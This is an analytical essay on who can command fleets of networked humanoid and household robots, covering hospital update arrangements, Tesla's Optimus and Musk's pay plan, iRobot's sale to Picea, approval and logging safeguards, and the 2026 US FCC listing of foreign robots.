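Suppose 500 hospitals each use 200 humanoids from the same maker to carry medicines, linen and meals. If the maker controls all the robots, it installs urgent security fixes within a day, whereas a hospital that controls its own robots tests every fix for two weeks before installing it.

With four urgent repairs a year, the robots are exposed to a known flaw for 4 days under the maker's control and 56 days under the hospital's. Assume that each exposed day carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on a given hospital through the flaw. The yearly chance is then 0.04% under the maker's control and 0.56% under the hospital's. Assume also that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of capturing the maker's servers, as in the earlier examples, and a 2% chance of capturing any one hospital's server, since a hospital has fewer security staff. Assume, generously,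 that local control fully protects a hospital from a break-in at the maker.

| | Maker controls all robots | Each hospital controls its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a given hospital loses control in a year | 1.04% | 2.55% |
| Hospitals affected in an average year | about 5 | about 13 |
| Chance that all 500 lose control at once | 1% | practically zero |

On these figures, a hospital considering only its own interests should leave control with the maker. A government worried about one attacker taking over 100,000 robots might prefer local control, even though more hospitals would suffer a break-in each year. Hospitals would bear that added risk while the benefit went mostly to everyone else, so they may need a subsidy or a legal requirement to choose local control. If hospitals could guard their servers as well as the maker does and install repairs in a day, their own risk would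 be the same under either arrangement.

Dividing control between the maker and the hospital gets some of the benefit of each having it. The maker signs each update, and the hospital's server holds it until someone there approves it, first for ten robots and then for the rest. An urgent repair installs itself after 24 hours unless the hospital objects. Attackers would use this faster route too, so the hospital needs someone who can object on any day, including weekends.

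A button on the robot should let a nurse stop it immediately, but a remote stop should let a robot that is supporting a patient help the patient sit down first. The maker's stop could expire after 12 hours unless the hospital renews it. That would give the maker enough time to deal with an overheating battery without letting it use the stop to pressure the hospital over unpaid rent. Once the stop expires, the hospital could restart robots that are still dangerous, and it should be liable if it does.

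The rental contract should list who may order a restriction and on what grounds, and the robots should accept only signed orders and log them. The log would show which key someone used to stop the robots, but not who told the keyholder to use it. With Starshield, even the first of these facts is still in dispute.

The hospital also has to keep working while the robots are stopped. If each of the 200 robots makes 30 deliveries a day, together they make 6,000. A porter making four deliveries an hour would make 32 in eight hours, so replacing all the robots would take about 188 porters a day. If a fifth of the deliveries are too urgent to postpone, 38 porters could cover those. A hospital that has kept no porters would have to accept whatever terms the maker set for turning the robots back on.

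## Tesla's Optimus and the ways an owner can lose or misuse control

If a manufacturer keeps remote access to its robots, whoever can give orders at the company can use that access. Tesla makes a humanoid robot called Optimus. On an earnings call on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk worried that he might build a "robot army" and then lose his position at Tesla. He would not be comfortable building it without "at least a strong influence", according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. He wanted at least 20% of Tesla's shares, which he thought would give him enough control over strategy without making him too powerful.

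### What the pay plan says about robots

Two weeks later, on 6 November, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him those shares, with 1.89 billion votes (77%) in favour and 565 million against. Under the terms in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), Musk can earn 423.7 million shares in twelve equal parts over ten years. To earn the first part, he has to bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet one of twelve operating targets, which include delivering a million robots. The second part requires $2.5 trillion and two targets, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all twelve.

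The plan counts any mobile AI product that Tesla makes, other than a vehicle, so both Optimus and a robot on wheels would qualify. A robot counts as delivered when control of it, in the accounting sense, first passes to someone outside the company. The customer would own the robot, but Tesla would probably keep the signing key and the update channel, as it does with its cars.

The plan ties Musk's influence to robots only loosely. He could earn eleven of the twelve parts without delivering any robots if he met the targets for profits, cars and self-driving. He could also earn shares after September 2028 based on market value alone if a new law or a war seriously hindered robot sales.

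Musk can vote each share as he likes once he has earned it, although he doesn't fully own it until 2033 or 2035 and generally cannot sell it for five years. Before he earns it, Tesla's corporate secretary votes it in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs.

### Why estimates of his stake differ

Estimates of Musk's stake if he earns the whole award run from 25% to nearly 29%. The difference probably comes from his 2018 pay package, which a Delaware court had cancelled. Tesla counts the new award as 12% of the company, so the lower estimate implies a starting stake of about 13%, which would leave out the 2018 package. The state's Supreme Court later reinstated that package, and by October 2026 Musk beneficially owned 19.8% of Tesla, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role*.

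The full award would raise Musk's stake in Tesla from 19.8% to 28.4%, close to the higher estimate, if the 19.8% leaves out the 424 million unearned shares. Tesla had 3,953 million shares in October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Assemblée générale de Tesla* (2026). On that assumption, Musk held about 699 million of the other 3,529 million, and the full award would bring him to 1,122 million of 3,953 million. Adding 12% to 19.8% would overstate his stake because the percentages refer to different totals.

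He could also end up with less. The plan pays him only for the rise in the share price, so he must give back $334.09 for each share he receives, in cash or in shares. If he paid in shares at a market value of $8.5 trillion, he would give up about 66 million of them and be left with about 27%.

If holders of 70% of the shares Musk doesn't own voted in a shareholder election, his opponents would currently need about 68% of those votes to defeat him. They would need about 78% if he earned and kept the full award.

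### Production so far

In October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started building Optimus on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called the robots "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, but did not say how many it had built. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) reports that first deliveries to other companies are due around the end of 2027, so the count towards the million is almost certainly still zero.

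Musk wants to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), though he said it would take at least a year, perhaps a little longer. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he said he expected the company to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

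The pay plan requires much less than that. Tesla has until September 2035 to deliver a million robots, so if deliveries begin at the end of 2027, it has to average about 2,500 a week, an eighth of Musk's goal. That is still 130,000 a year, more than three times what the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

Tesla may have a sizeable fleet of Optimus robots before it has any customers for them. It plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks and supply training data for the next version of the model. These robots would not count as delivered, because Tesla would make, own and operate them.

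### Votes and commands

A shareholder with 28% of the votes cannot send commands to any robot, but an engineer who owns no shares may be able to send them to the whole fleet. The table compares what four groups can do. The times for the chief executive and the engineer are estimates, since companies differ in how they release software.

| Who | What they can do | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
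| Shareholders | Elect directors, vote on pay plans and mergers | Over a year to replace most of the board |
| Directors | Dismiss the chief executive, set rules for releasing software | Hours or days |
| Chief executive | Order an update, dismiss an engineer who refuses to send it | Minutes to order, hours or days to carry out |
| Engineer with release rights | Send software to the fleet | Minutes, if nobody else has to approve it |

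Shareholders cannot replace Tesla's board quickly because only three of its nine directors stand for election each year. Replacing a majority would take two annual meetings, and the last two were nearly 13 months apart. In November 2025, 54% of the votes cast supported electing every director annually. Tesla replied that the change needs the support of two thirds of all shares, including those not voted, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm*.

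Suing the directors on the company's behalf is also difficult. Tesla's rules require those suing to hold 3% of its shares, worth about $40 billion at the price on the day of Musk's award. Shareholders rejected a proposal to remove this requirement.

The directors can dismiss Musk at any time, with or without cause. He had earned none of the award as of October 2026, so he would have lost all of it if they had dismissed him then. He would have kept his other shares and could have voted them against the directors at the next election. If they dismiss him later without cause, he keeps whatever he has earned. Cause includes a continued, wilful refusal to follow the board's reasonable instructions. A board that had forbidden fleet-wide commands without its consent would therefore be in a stronger position to dismiss him for cause than one that had never discussed them.

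Directors can only respond to what they know about. If the board first learns of an order like the reported Starlink shutdown around Kherson from the news, it cannot undo the effects, even if it dismisses the person who gave the order. When the board dismisses a chief executive, it should cancel his logins before telling him.

Musk's votes therefore matter mainly because they help him remain chief executive, the position from which he can give orders.

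### Musk's reason and his critics' objections

Musk's worry is reasonable, because someone who builds a million robots and then loses control of the company can't prevent the next chief executive from misusing them. A large shareholder also makes a hostile takeover harder and would lose a great deal of money if the robots hurt people. But at the price on the day of the award, half of Tesla's shares would cost about $660 billion, which very few buyers could raise, whatever Musk's stake.

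The extra votes would also protect Musk if he misused the robots himself, or if someone else had gained power over him. He seems to accept this in part, since he asked for influence that stops short of making him too powerful. Whether other shareholders could still remove him at 28% depends largely on how many of them vote.

His critics mostly objected to the size of the award and to the people who would administer it. SHARE (2025), a Canadian non-profit that works with investors, urged shareholders to vote against it, arguing that most of the directors had close ties to Musk and that the plan left them so much discretion that shareholders "cannot be confident of impartial treatment". In an article that Tesla included in its filing, Laura Montoya, New Mexico's state treasurer, called it "unconscionable" to offer so much to keep Musk at a company he had "already badly damaged". On the earnings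 call, Musk described ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on their votes, as "corporate terrorists" for opposing the award.

Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, replied that the plan rewards only future performance and that Musk "gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals". This partly answers Montoya, who objected to rewarding Musk after poor results, but it does not answer SHARE's objection about the directors, who decide whether Musk has met the goals and whether outside events excuse him from the robot target. The plan reserves these decisions for directors with no personal interest in the outcome, as Texas law defines it. SHARE objects that a director can meet a legal definition and still be reluctant to oppose Musk.

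Ira Ehrenpreis, for example, chairs the Tesla board committees that set Musk's pay and nominate directors, and in February 2026 he joined the board of Musk's SpaceX, according to Mint. A board like this might approve a fair pay award, but it is less likely to notice early, and say publicly, that its chief executive is misusing a fleet of robots.

### How someone else can use an owner's authority

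An owner is compromised when someone else is using the owner's authority. The owner may be a company, a chief executive or an employee acting for either. In each case the robots receive a genuine command, so their security checks do not stop it.

A login is the easiest thing to steal. In March 2021, hackers found an administrator's login for Verkada, an American security-camera company, exposed on the internet. They said it let them watch through about 150,000 cameras in hospitals, jails and businesses, including a Tesla site in Shanghai. The login existed so that Verkada's staff could help customers, who had done nothing wrong.

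An attacker can also bribe an insider. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported him, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty. The offer was tiny compared with the $660 billion that half of Tesla's shares would cost. Musk's votes protect Tesla from a takeover through share purchases, but not from bribery.

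Planting an insider takes longer than recruiting one, but a planted insider doesn't have to be persuaded. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression program found on many Linux computers, and gained the right to release new versions. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden way into the computers that ran them. Another engineer noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual and discovered the hidden access before most computers had installed the affected versions. Jia Tan's identity is still unknown.

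Even honest people can be coerced into giving up control. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom before the police freed him. Someone who wanted a robot maker's signing key could do the same to the person who holds it. Governments can also coerce an owner through legal orders.

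The remaining routes, purchase and bankruptcy, are legal and usually public.

### How iRobot's fleet changed hands

iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, went through both. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022 for $1.7 billion, a price it later reduced to $1.4 billion, but the deal collapsed in January 2024 after opposition from regulators. By late 2025, iRobot had less than $25 million in cash, according to Thubron, in *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy after 35 years*.

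iRobot filed for bankruptcy that December with about $190 million in debt and a plan to sell itself to Picea, the Chinese company that built most of its robots. A judge approved the plan after noting its "overwhelming support" among creditors (The Business Times, *Roomba maker’s sale to Chinese manufacturer approved by US bankruptcy judge*). Picea acquired all of iRobot's shares on 23 January 2026 (iRobot, 2026).

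Picea was also one of iRobot's secured lenders, so it had a claim on the company's assets if iRobot failed to repay. A supplier that lends to a struggling maker can thus end up owning it without winning an auction. Picea already knew how the robots worked because it had built them, and the purchase gave it control of the company that ran their servers and updates.

The Roombas stayed where they were, and their owners had little say. In an American bankruptcy, customers can generally vote only if the company owes them something. The court's main task is to treat creditors fairly, and the creditors here were content because even the junior ones were to be paid in full. A buyer bases its price for a bankrupt maker on the profit it expects, so the price need not reflect the harm someone could do with the robots.

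iRobot did create a safeguard. A separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, is responsible for protecting US customers' data. It has an independent board of US citizens and its own data security officer. Clubic's *Après le rachat de iRobot par la Chine, que deviennent vos données* compares it to Project Texas, a similar arrangement that TikTok proposed and then abandoned because it could not reach an agreement with the American government.

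Roombas map people's homes, so protecting the data is worthwhile, but iRobot's announcement does not mention who signs software updates or who can send commands. If those powers stayed with the main company, Picea could direct the company to change what the robots do without seeing a customer's floor plan. This gap is minor for a vacuum cleaner, but if a humanoid maker were sold, the power to send commands would matter more than the data.

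A maker can also fail without finding a buyer. In December 2024 Embodied, which made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. It later released software that let owners run a server themselves. Without a similar option, the owners of a failed maker's humanoids might accept updates from anyone who offered to get the robots working again.

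### Which safeguards work against which route

A maker can adopt three safeguards on its own: requiring several people to approve fleet-wide commands, having outsiders keep a log, and holding a review whenever ownership changes. None of them covers every way an owner can lose or misuse control.

| Route | Several approvers | Outside log | Ownership review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stolen login | Blocks it | Reveals it | No effect |
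| One bribed or planted insider | Blocks it if the others check properly | Reveals it | No effect |
| One coerced keyholder | Blocks it | Reveals it | No effect |
| Improper order from the chief executive | Depends on whether approvers can refuse | Informs the directors | No effect |
| Purchase or bankruptcy | Weak, since the new owner can replace the approvers | Useful if it survives the sale | Main protection |

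Requiring several approvers works best when the robots themselves reject any fleet-wide command without enough signatures. It is weakest against the chief executive, who can pressure all the approvers at once. Suppose each approver independently has a 70% chance of approving an improper order. If the order needs the consent of three particular people, the chief executive has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of success. If any three members of a team of ten can approve it, his chance rises to 99.8%, because he can keep asking until he finds three who agree.

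The larger team is convenient because someone is always available to approve an urgent repair. A maker could let that team approve only repairs that an outside body has also checked, and require approval from the three named people for everything else. The chief executive should need the board's consent to dismiss any of those three, because otherwise he could replace the ones who refuse.

The rule also has to define a fleet-wide command. If it covers only commands sent to 100 or more robots, an insider could reach a fleet of 10,000 by sending 102 separate commands, each to 99 robots or fewer. Limiting the total number of robots one person can command in a day would prevent this. Stopping robots in an emergency should need fewer approvals than making them move.

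### A log that the company cannot edit

An insider who can command the fleet may also be able to delete the log of their commands. Copying each log entry immediately to an outside body prevents this, provided that nobody can send a command without logging it. The robots could enforce this condition by rejecting any fleet-wide command without a signed receipt from the log.

Web browsers already use a version of this method. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates, including one that someone used to spy on Google users in Iran. Google's engineers then developed public logs of certificates. Chrome now rejects a new certificate from a public issuer unless it comes with proof that it was logged, so a website's owner can check whether anyone has obtained a false one. An intruder can still issue a false certificate,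 but the logs make it hard to use one secretly.

A robot log has the same limitation, and it has to be read sooner to be useful. A robot can walk 3.6 kilometres in an hour, so an auditor who reads the log once a week would learn what had happened long after it was over. The outside body needs an automatic alarm for unusual commands and the power to withhold further receipts while it telephones the company. Withholding receipts could halt legitimate work, so the power should lapse after a few hours unless the directors extend it.

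The alarm should also go directly to the directors, because it will not reach them when they most need it if it goes through the chief executive's office. The entries can leave out hospital floor plans and patients' names, since the outside body only needs to know who sent what kind of command, to how many robots, and when.

### Review when ownership changes

When a maker gets a new owner, that owner can normally replace the approvers and cancel the contract for the log. A review would let somebody examine the buyer first, but it would have to be quick. iRobot went from filing for bankruptcy to new ownership in less than two months, and it had too little cash to wait long for an inspector.

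The maker could prepare by placing part of its signing key with an outside body while it is still financially healthy. A buyer would get the company at once but, until the review was complete, could send only security repairs, and only with the outside body's approval. Lenders would object because this would lower the price a buyer would pay, and they would have the most influence over a maker that needed money. Customers should ask for the arrangement when they sign the contract, and should ask who physically holds the key. An American company in bankruptcy can ask the court to release it from many of its contracts, which could include a promise to consult customers, but the outside body would still have its part of the key.

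A change of ownership is also hard to define. Under Tesla's pay plan, control changes if, for example, someone new acquires more than half of the votes, or if new directors make up a majority within a year without the old board's support. A review that used this definition would not cover Musk's rise from about 20% to 28%, a new chief executive, or a change in which engineers can release software.

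A merger with SpaceX might also go unreviewed, depending on its terms. In December 2026 MarketBeat reported that committees from both companies were studying a possible combination but had not agreed on one. Tesla's shareholders would vote on it separately, but they would presumably care mainly about the price. A merger would put Optimus and Starlink under one management, so the same person could have authority over both the robots and a network that might carry their commands. Any change in who can approve a fleet-wide command would be a better trigger for a review, whether or not shares change hands.

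## Chinese production, the American import ban and state power over makers

A government may be able to take control of a robot fleet by ordering the maker to hand it over, without buying the company or breaking into its servers, if the company and its engineers are within the government's reach. China's government is in that position for most humanoids. Chinese makers shipped roughly 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to AUVSI (2026), an American trade association for drones and ground robots. Analysts cited in HotHardware's *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats* put the share nearer 85%. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 gives Chinese makers 95% and Smart Analytics Global's gives them 97%, so their share has probably risen since.

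### Two makers or one country

Omdia counts about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, with more than 5,000 each from Unitree and AgiBot, or about a third of the market each. Counterpoint counts 16,000 and attributes about 3,100 to Unitree, just under a fifth. Part of the gap probably arises because Omdia counts robots that makers have shipped, while Counterpoint counts robots that customers have installed. A robot in a dealer's storeroom at the end of the year therefore appears only in Omdia's figure. The firms may also disagree about which of Unitree's models are humanoids. Omdia's figure is more useful for assessing control of a fleet, because a robot in a storeroom can receive Unitree's updates as soon as someone connects it.

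Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all makers' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a market with one maker and 1,000 for a market with ten equal makers. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. On Omdia's figures, Unitree and AgiBot each have about a third of the market, so together they contribute 2 × 33.3², or about 2,200. If none of the other makers has more than 5%, they add at most 170 in total. If Unitree instead has the share Counterpoint gives it and AgiBot still has a third, the two contribute about 1,500, and the index for the whole market might fall just below 1,800.

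Treating China as a single supplier gives a much higher figure. A share of 85% contributes 85², or 7,225, and a share of 90% contributes 8,100.

The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two robots picked at random have the same supplier, which is about 22% for the same maker and at least 72% for the same country. If harm rises with the square of the number of robots captured, as in the earlier example, and an attacker has the same chance of breaking into each maker, the expected harm is proportional to the index. On Omdia's figures, it is a little over a fifth of what it would be if one company made all the robots.

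The index by maker is the right measure of the risk that a thief steals a signing key or a chief executive misuses one. A government can give orders to every maker on its territory, so the index by country is the better measure of that risk. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, which offers some protection against thieves but very little against Beijing. Beijing could reach about two thirds of the robots shipped in 2025 through orders to just two companies, without the other makers needing to know.

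### Magnets and other parts

A maker outside China may still depend on Chinese parts. A humanoid has dozens of electric motors, and most of them use rare-earth magnets. China makes about 90% of the world's supply of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them, and Musk told investors that this had affected Optimus because China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

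A government that withholds magnets can slow the production of new robots and make repairs harder. It can't stop or steer robots already at work, because magnets can't be used to send them commands. A maker can also protect itself with a stockpile. Tesla would need to build an average of 130,000 robots a year to meet its pay plan's target. If each robot needs 3 kilograms of magnets, a company building at that rate would use 390 tonnes a year, and a six-month reserve would fit on about ten lorries.

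Parts that contain their own software are a greater danger to the fleet. A cellular modem, for example, may take updates from its own manufacturer, and someone who controls the modem may be able to cut the robot's connection or attack its main computer. Such a part might cost $50 in a robot with $20,000 worth of components.

### The American listing of July 2026

In July 2026 the White House convened a group of federal agencies to examine foreign robots. On 27 July the group sent its findings to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the next day the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on the list can't get the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The FCC (2026) explained in its notice that the law requires it to list whatever the security agencies find to be an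 unacceptable risk. It had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign routers in March 2026.

The FCC listing covers robots from every foreign country, although headlines such as The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) mention only China. The listing applies to machines that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds, and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers therefore count, while cars, drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms do not.

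The agencies gave two reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy if supplies stopped, and foreign intelligence services could use the robots to watch Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". Their evidence included the DJI flaw, which National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes as giving access to as many as 7,000 robots inside American homes. Azdoufal's scan covered 24 countries, so the number in American homes must have been smaller. The scan is good evidence of the surveillance risk, but much weaker evidence that anyone could commandeer the robots.

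The flaws in Unitree's robots are better evidence that a stranger could take one over. But they are evidence of careless design, and an intruder from any country could exploit them. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government has used a commercial robot in this way.

### A test of where the parts come from

The listing does not cover a robot if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Parts from allies such as Japan count as foreign.

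Suppose an American company assembles a robot in Ohio from $12,000 of American parts and $8,000 of Japanese parts. The robot fails the test because only 60% of its parts by cost are American, even if the company holds the signing key and runs the servers itself. A second robot, also assembled in Ohio, has $14,000 of American parts and $6,000 of Chinese parts, including the modem. It passes with 70% American parts, though it would fail in 2029.

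The third robot has $16,000 of American parts, but a Chinese company designed it, wrote its software and holds the signing key in Hangzhou. It passes because the origin of its design and software is not part of the test. The agencies' definition of a robot includes its software and the weights of its AI model, but as Sidley points out, only the hardware determines whether the listing covers a particular robot.

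A domestic-content test addresses the agencies' first reason, because a country that makes its own parts is harder to cut off, but it does much less to address remote control. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which Sidley calls the closest comparison, deals with control more directly. It phases in restrictions on software and connection hardware with links to China or Russia, starting with software in model year 2027 cars.

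### What remains legal

The listing blocks only new models. Shops can still import and sell any foreign robot the FCC approved before 28 July 2026, and people can keep the robots they have. The listing does not affect what the federal government buys or uses, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The number of Chinese robots in America can therefore keep growing through sales of older models, while a newer model would need an exemption even if its security were better.

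Under FCC rules from December 2025, the maker of a listed product cannot change it, even with a small security patch. The FCC waived this rule for robots on the day of the listing, so until at least 1 January 2029 makers can send software updates that protect consumers. The waiver does not cover hardware changes.

The FCC's waiver lets Chinese makers keep updating robots already in American homes. This was a sensible choice, because without patches every known flaw in those robots would have stayed open, and that harm was more certain than a malicious update. But the update channels are also the makers' most direct route to control of their fleets. If the waiver lapses in 2029, owners will be left without patches.

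### The Pentagon's exemptions

A foreign maker can ask the Pentagon to exempt a robot from the import ban. The company must reveal its owners and suppliers and submit a plan to move production to the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. It must apply by 1 January 2028. The Pentagon's decision is final, and a company that breaks its promises can lose the exemption and the right to apply again.

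The first exemptions came in September 2026. The Swedish company Husqvarna received one for robotic lawnmowers on 9 September, and the Indian company ANSCER Robotics received one for warehouse robots on 18 September. Neither exemption has an expiry date, but both companies must keep to their plans, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more, for a floor cleaner, warehouse vehicles and other mobile robots. Four of these five went to American companies that rely on foreign production. None of the seven companies is Chinese, and Steptoe does not describe any of the exempted robots as a humanoid.

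### Two bills called the GUARD Act

Congress has been considering measures that would fill some of the gaps in the listing, including two separate ones called the GUARD Act.

| Measure | Robots it covers | What it restricts | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCC listing | New foreign-produced mobile robots from any country | Import and sale | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| GUARD Act, section 163 of the House defence bill | Humanoids from foreign adversaries | Purchases by the Pentagon | Passed the House on 22 July; Congress still negotiating the final bill |
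| GUARD Act, H.R. 9129 | Humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries | FCC approval, and so import and sale | House committee hearing in July |
| American Security Robotics Act | Ground robots from adversaries such as China | Purchase and use by the whole federal government | Announced by senators of both parties in March |

Section 163 is the closest to becoming law. It only covers the military buying Chinese robots, although Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, describes it as a ban on using them. Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's blog, expects little practical effect because other rules already limit what the Pentagon can buy. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate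 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still negotiating on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*), and the matter seems to have been unresolved in early December.

Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) describes the other GUARD Act, which would have the security agencies review robots from adversary countries for the Covered List. The FCC listing made much of the bill redundant within a week of the hearing. The bill would still differ usefully from the listing because, according to AUVSI, it expressly protects makers in allied countries.

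The American Security Robotics Act would go furthest in restricting the government's own use of Chinese robots. According to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026), it would let the military and police study them only if the robots could not send data to China or receive data from it. Unlike the parts test, this condition addresses who could command the robot.

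### The case for acting early

Supporters of the ban cite drones as a precedent. Michael Robbins, the head of AUVSI, told Congress that a single subsidised Chinese company made up 96% of the drones detected in American airspace before the United States imposed meaningful restrictions. He said that China was repeating the method with robots, with more than $20 billion in subsidies in 2024 and 2025. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* quotes him as saying, "The longer we wait, the more the installed base grows". Waiting makes a ban more burdensome because somebody will have to replace or distrust every robot already in use.

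The argument for restricting Chinese humanoids early is strong because replacing them becomes more expensive as their numbers grow. At $50,000 each, replacing 500 robots would cost a country $25 million, and replacing 500,000 would cost $25 billion. By the time there are 500,000, hospitals and warehouses will also have arranged their work around them. The argument holds even if the chance of Chinese interference is small, as long as the restrictions cost little now and would reduce the danger.

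Robbins also called each Chinese robot "a Trojan horse on American soil", which goes well beyond the evidence. AUVSI has expertise, but its members include companies that compete with Chinese makers, so it also has a commercial interest in the ban.

### The charge of protectionism

Beijing has long responded to American restrictions on Chinese technology companies by accusing Washington of stretching national security to shut out competitors. Statements by supporters of the robot listing lend that accusation some weight. In the FCC's collection of endorsements, *What They Are Saying* (2026), the American robot maker Standard Bots celebrates that subsidised foreign robots will not be allowed to dominate the industry "as they did solar". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* calls the listing mainly a security measure but welcomes "a protected commercial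 market" for American manufacturers.

A policy can serve both purposes, and supporters who profit from it may still be right about the danger. A fairer test is whether the listing treats equally risky robots alike, and it does not. It covers a Swedish lawnmower unless the maker promises to invest in America, but exempts a Chinese-designed humanoid with enough American parts. The promise to hire workers and build factory space has little to do with whether someone abroad can send the lawnmower a command. The promise would make more sense as protection against a supply cutoff, but then it is odd to treat Japanese or German parts as if they came from China.

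It is therefore largely fair to say that the listing works as protectionism, but that doesn't disprove the risk of Chinese control, which depends on what the Chinese government can make a company do.

### What a government can order a maker to do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Another article allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. The law does not mention robots or software updates, and people disagree about how far it reaches. It requires the agencies to respect people's rights, and Chinese officials have said it does not oblige companies to break the law in other countries. These limits offer foreign customers little protection, because Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party and a company would be unlikely to win a case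 against the security services.

A less well-known rule, in force since September 2021, may matter as much. It requires makers of network products in China to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers told Unitree about the UniPwn Bluetooth flaw about four months before they published it. If the rule applied and Unitree obeyed it, the ministry learned of the flaw months before the robots' owners did. It is not publicly known whether Unitree reported it. A government that receives such reports early could use the flaws to break into robots without further help from the maker.

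The state can also influence makers without legal orders. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that Unitree had received state money and contributed to defence research, and the Pentagon has since put the company on its list of Chinese military companies. The committee is a determined critic of China, and neither the money nor the listing proves that Beijing directs Unitree's engineers. But a company that depends on state funds has a reason to agree to officials' informal requests.

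The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the American president order companies to put national needs ahead of other customers, as Donald Trump did in 2020 when he directed General Motors to make ventilators. Such an order could give the army the first robots off a production line. It is much less clear that the act could force a maker to change the behavior of robots it has already sold.

Two other American cases more closely resemble an order to hand over or use the signing key. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email company, to hand over its private key. The FBI wanted to monitor one user, but the key would have exposed the messages of about 400,000. Its owner, Ladar Levison, eventually complied and shut the company down, while a court order stopped him from telling his customers why. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write and sign special software so that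 the FBI could unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and fought the order in public. The FBI withdrew after about six weeks because it had found another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to sign software against its will.

Washington and Beijing can both put pressure on a maker, but an American company, unlike a Chinese one, has a real chance of resisting through independent courts, a free press and rival politicians. That protection takes time. Apple had six weeks to argue about one phone, whereas a robot fleet can receive an order in minutes. A maker that obeys an emergency order and sues afterwards cannot undo what its robots have done. American courts also protect customers abroad less well. Norwegians whose hospital uses American humanoids cannot vote in American elections and might never learn that a court had issued a secret order.

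The new exemptions give Washington another way to pressure foreign makers. A foreign maker with a half-built factory in Texas can keep selling in the United States only as long as the Pentagon is satisfied with it. If an official asked for access to its fleet, the company could legally refuse, but it would have to consider that it might lose its exemption.

### Moving control from one country to another

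Whether the ban reduces the concentration of control depends on who replaces the Chinese makers. The table shows three hypothetical cases for an America with 100,000 humanoids, all using assumed market shares. In the first, Chinese companies sell freely, and five of them have 14% of the robots each, while three American companies have 10% each. In the second, three American companies have 60%, 25% and 15%. In the third, three American companies have 20% each, and four makers from different allied countries have 10% each.

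| | Chinese makers sell freely | American makers only | American and allied makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herfindahl index by maker | 1,280 | 4,450 | 1,600 |
| Robots of the largest maker | 14,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Most robots one foreign government could reach through its own makers | 70,000 | none | 10,000 |
| Robots Washington could reach through American makers | 30,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

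In the second case the ban does what its supporters want, since Beijing can no longer order a maker to take over 70,000 robots in America. But one American company now has 60,000, and Washington can reach every robot in the country through companies under its jurisdiction. Chinese hackers could still try to steal the American company's key.

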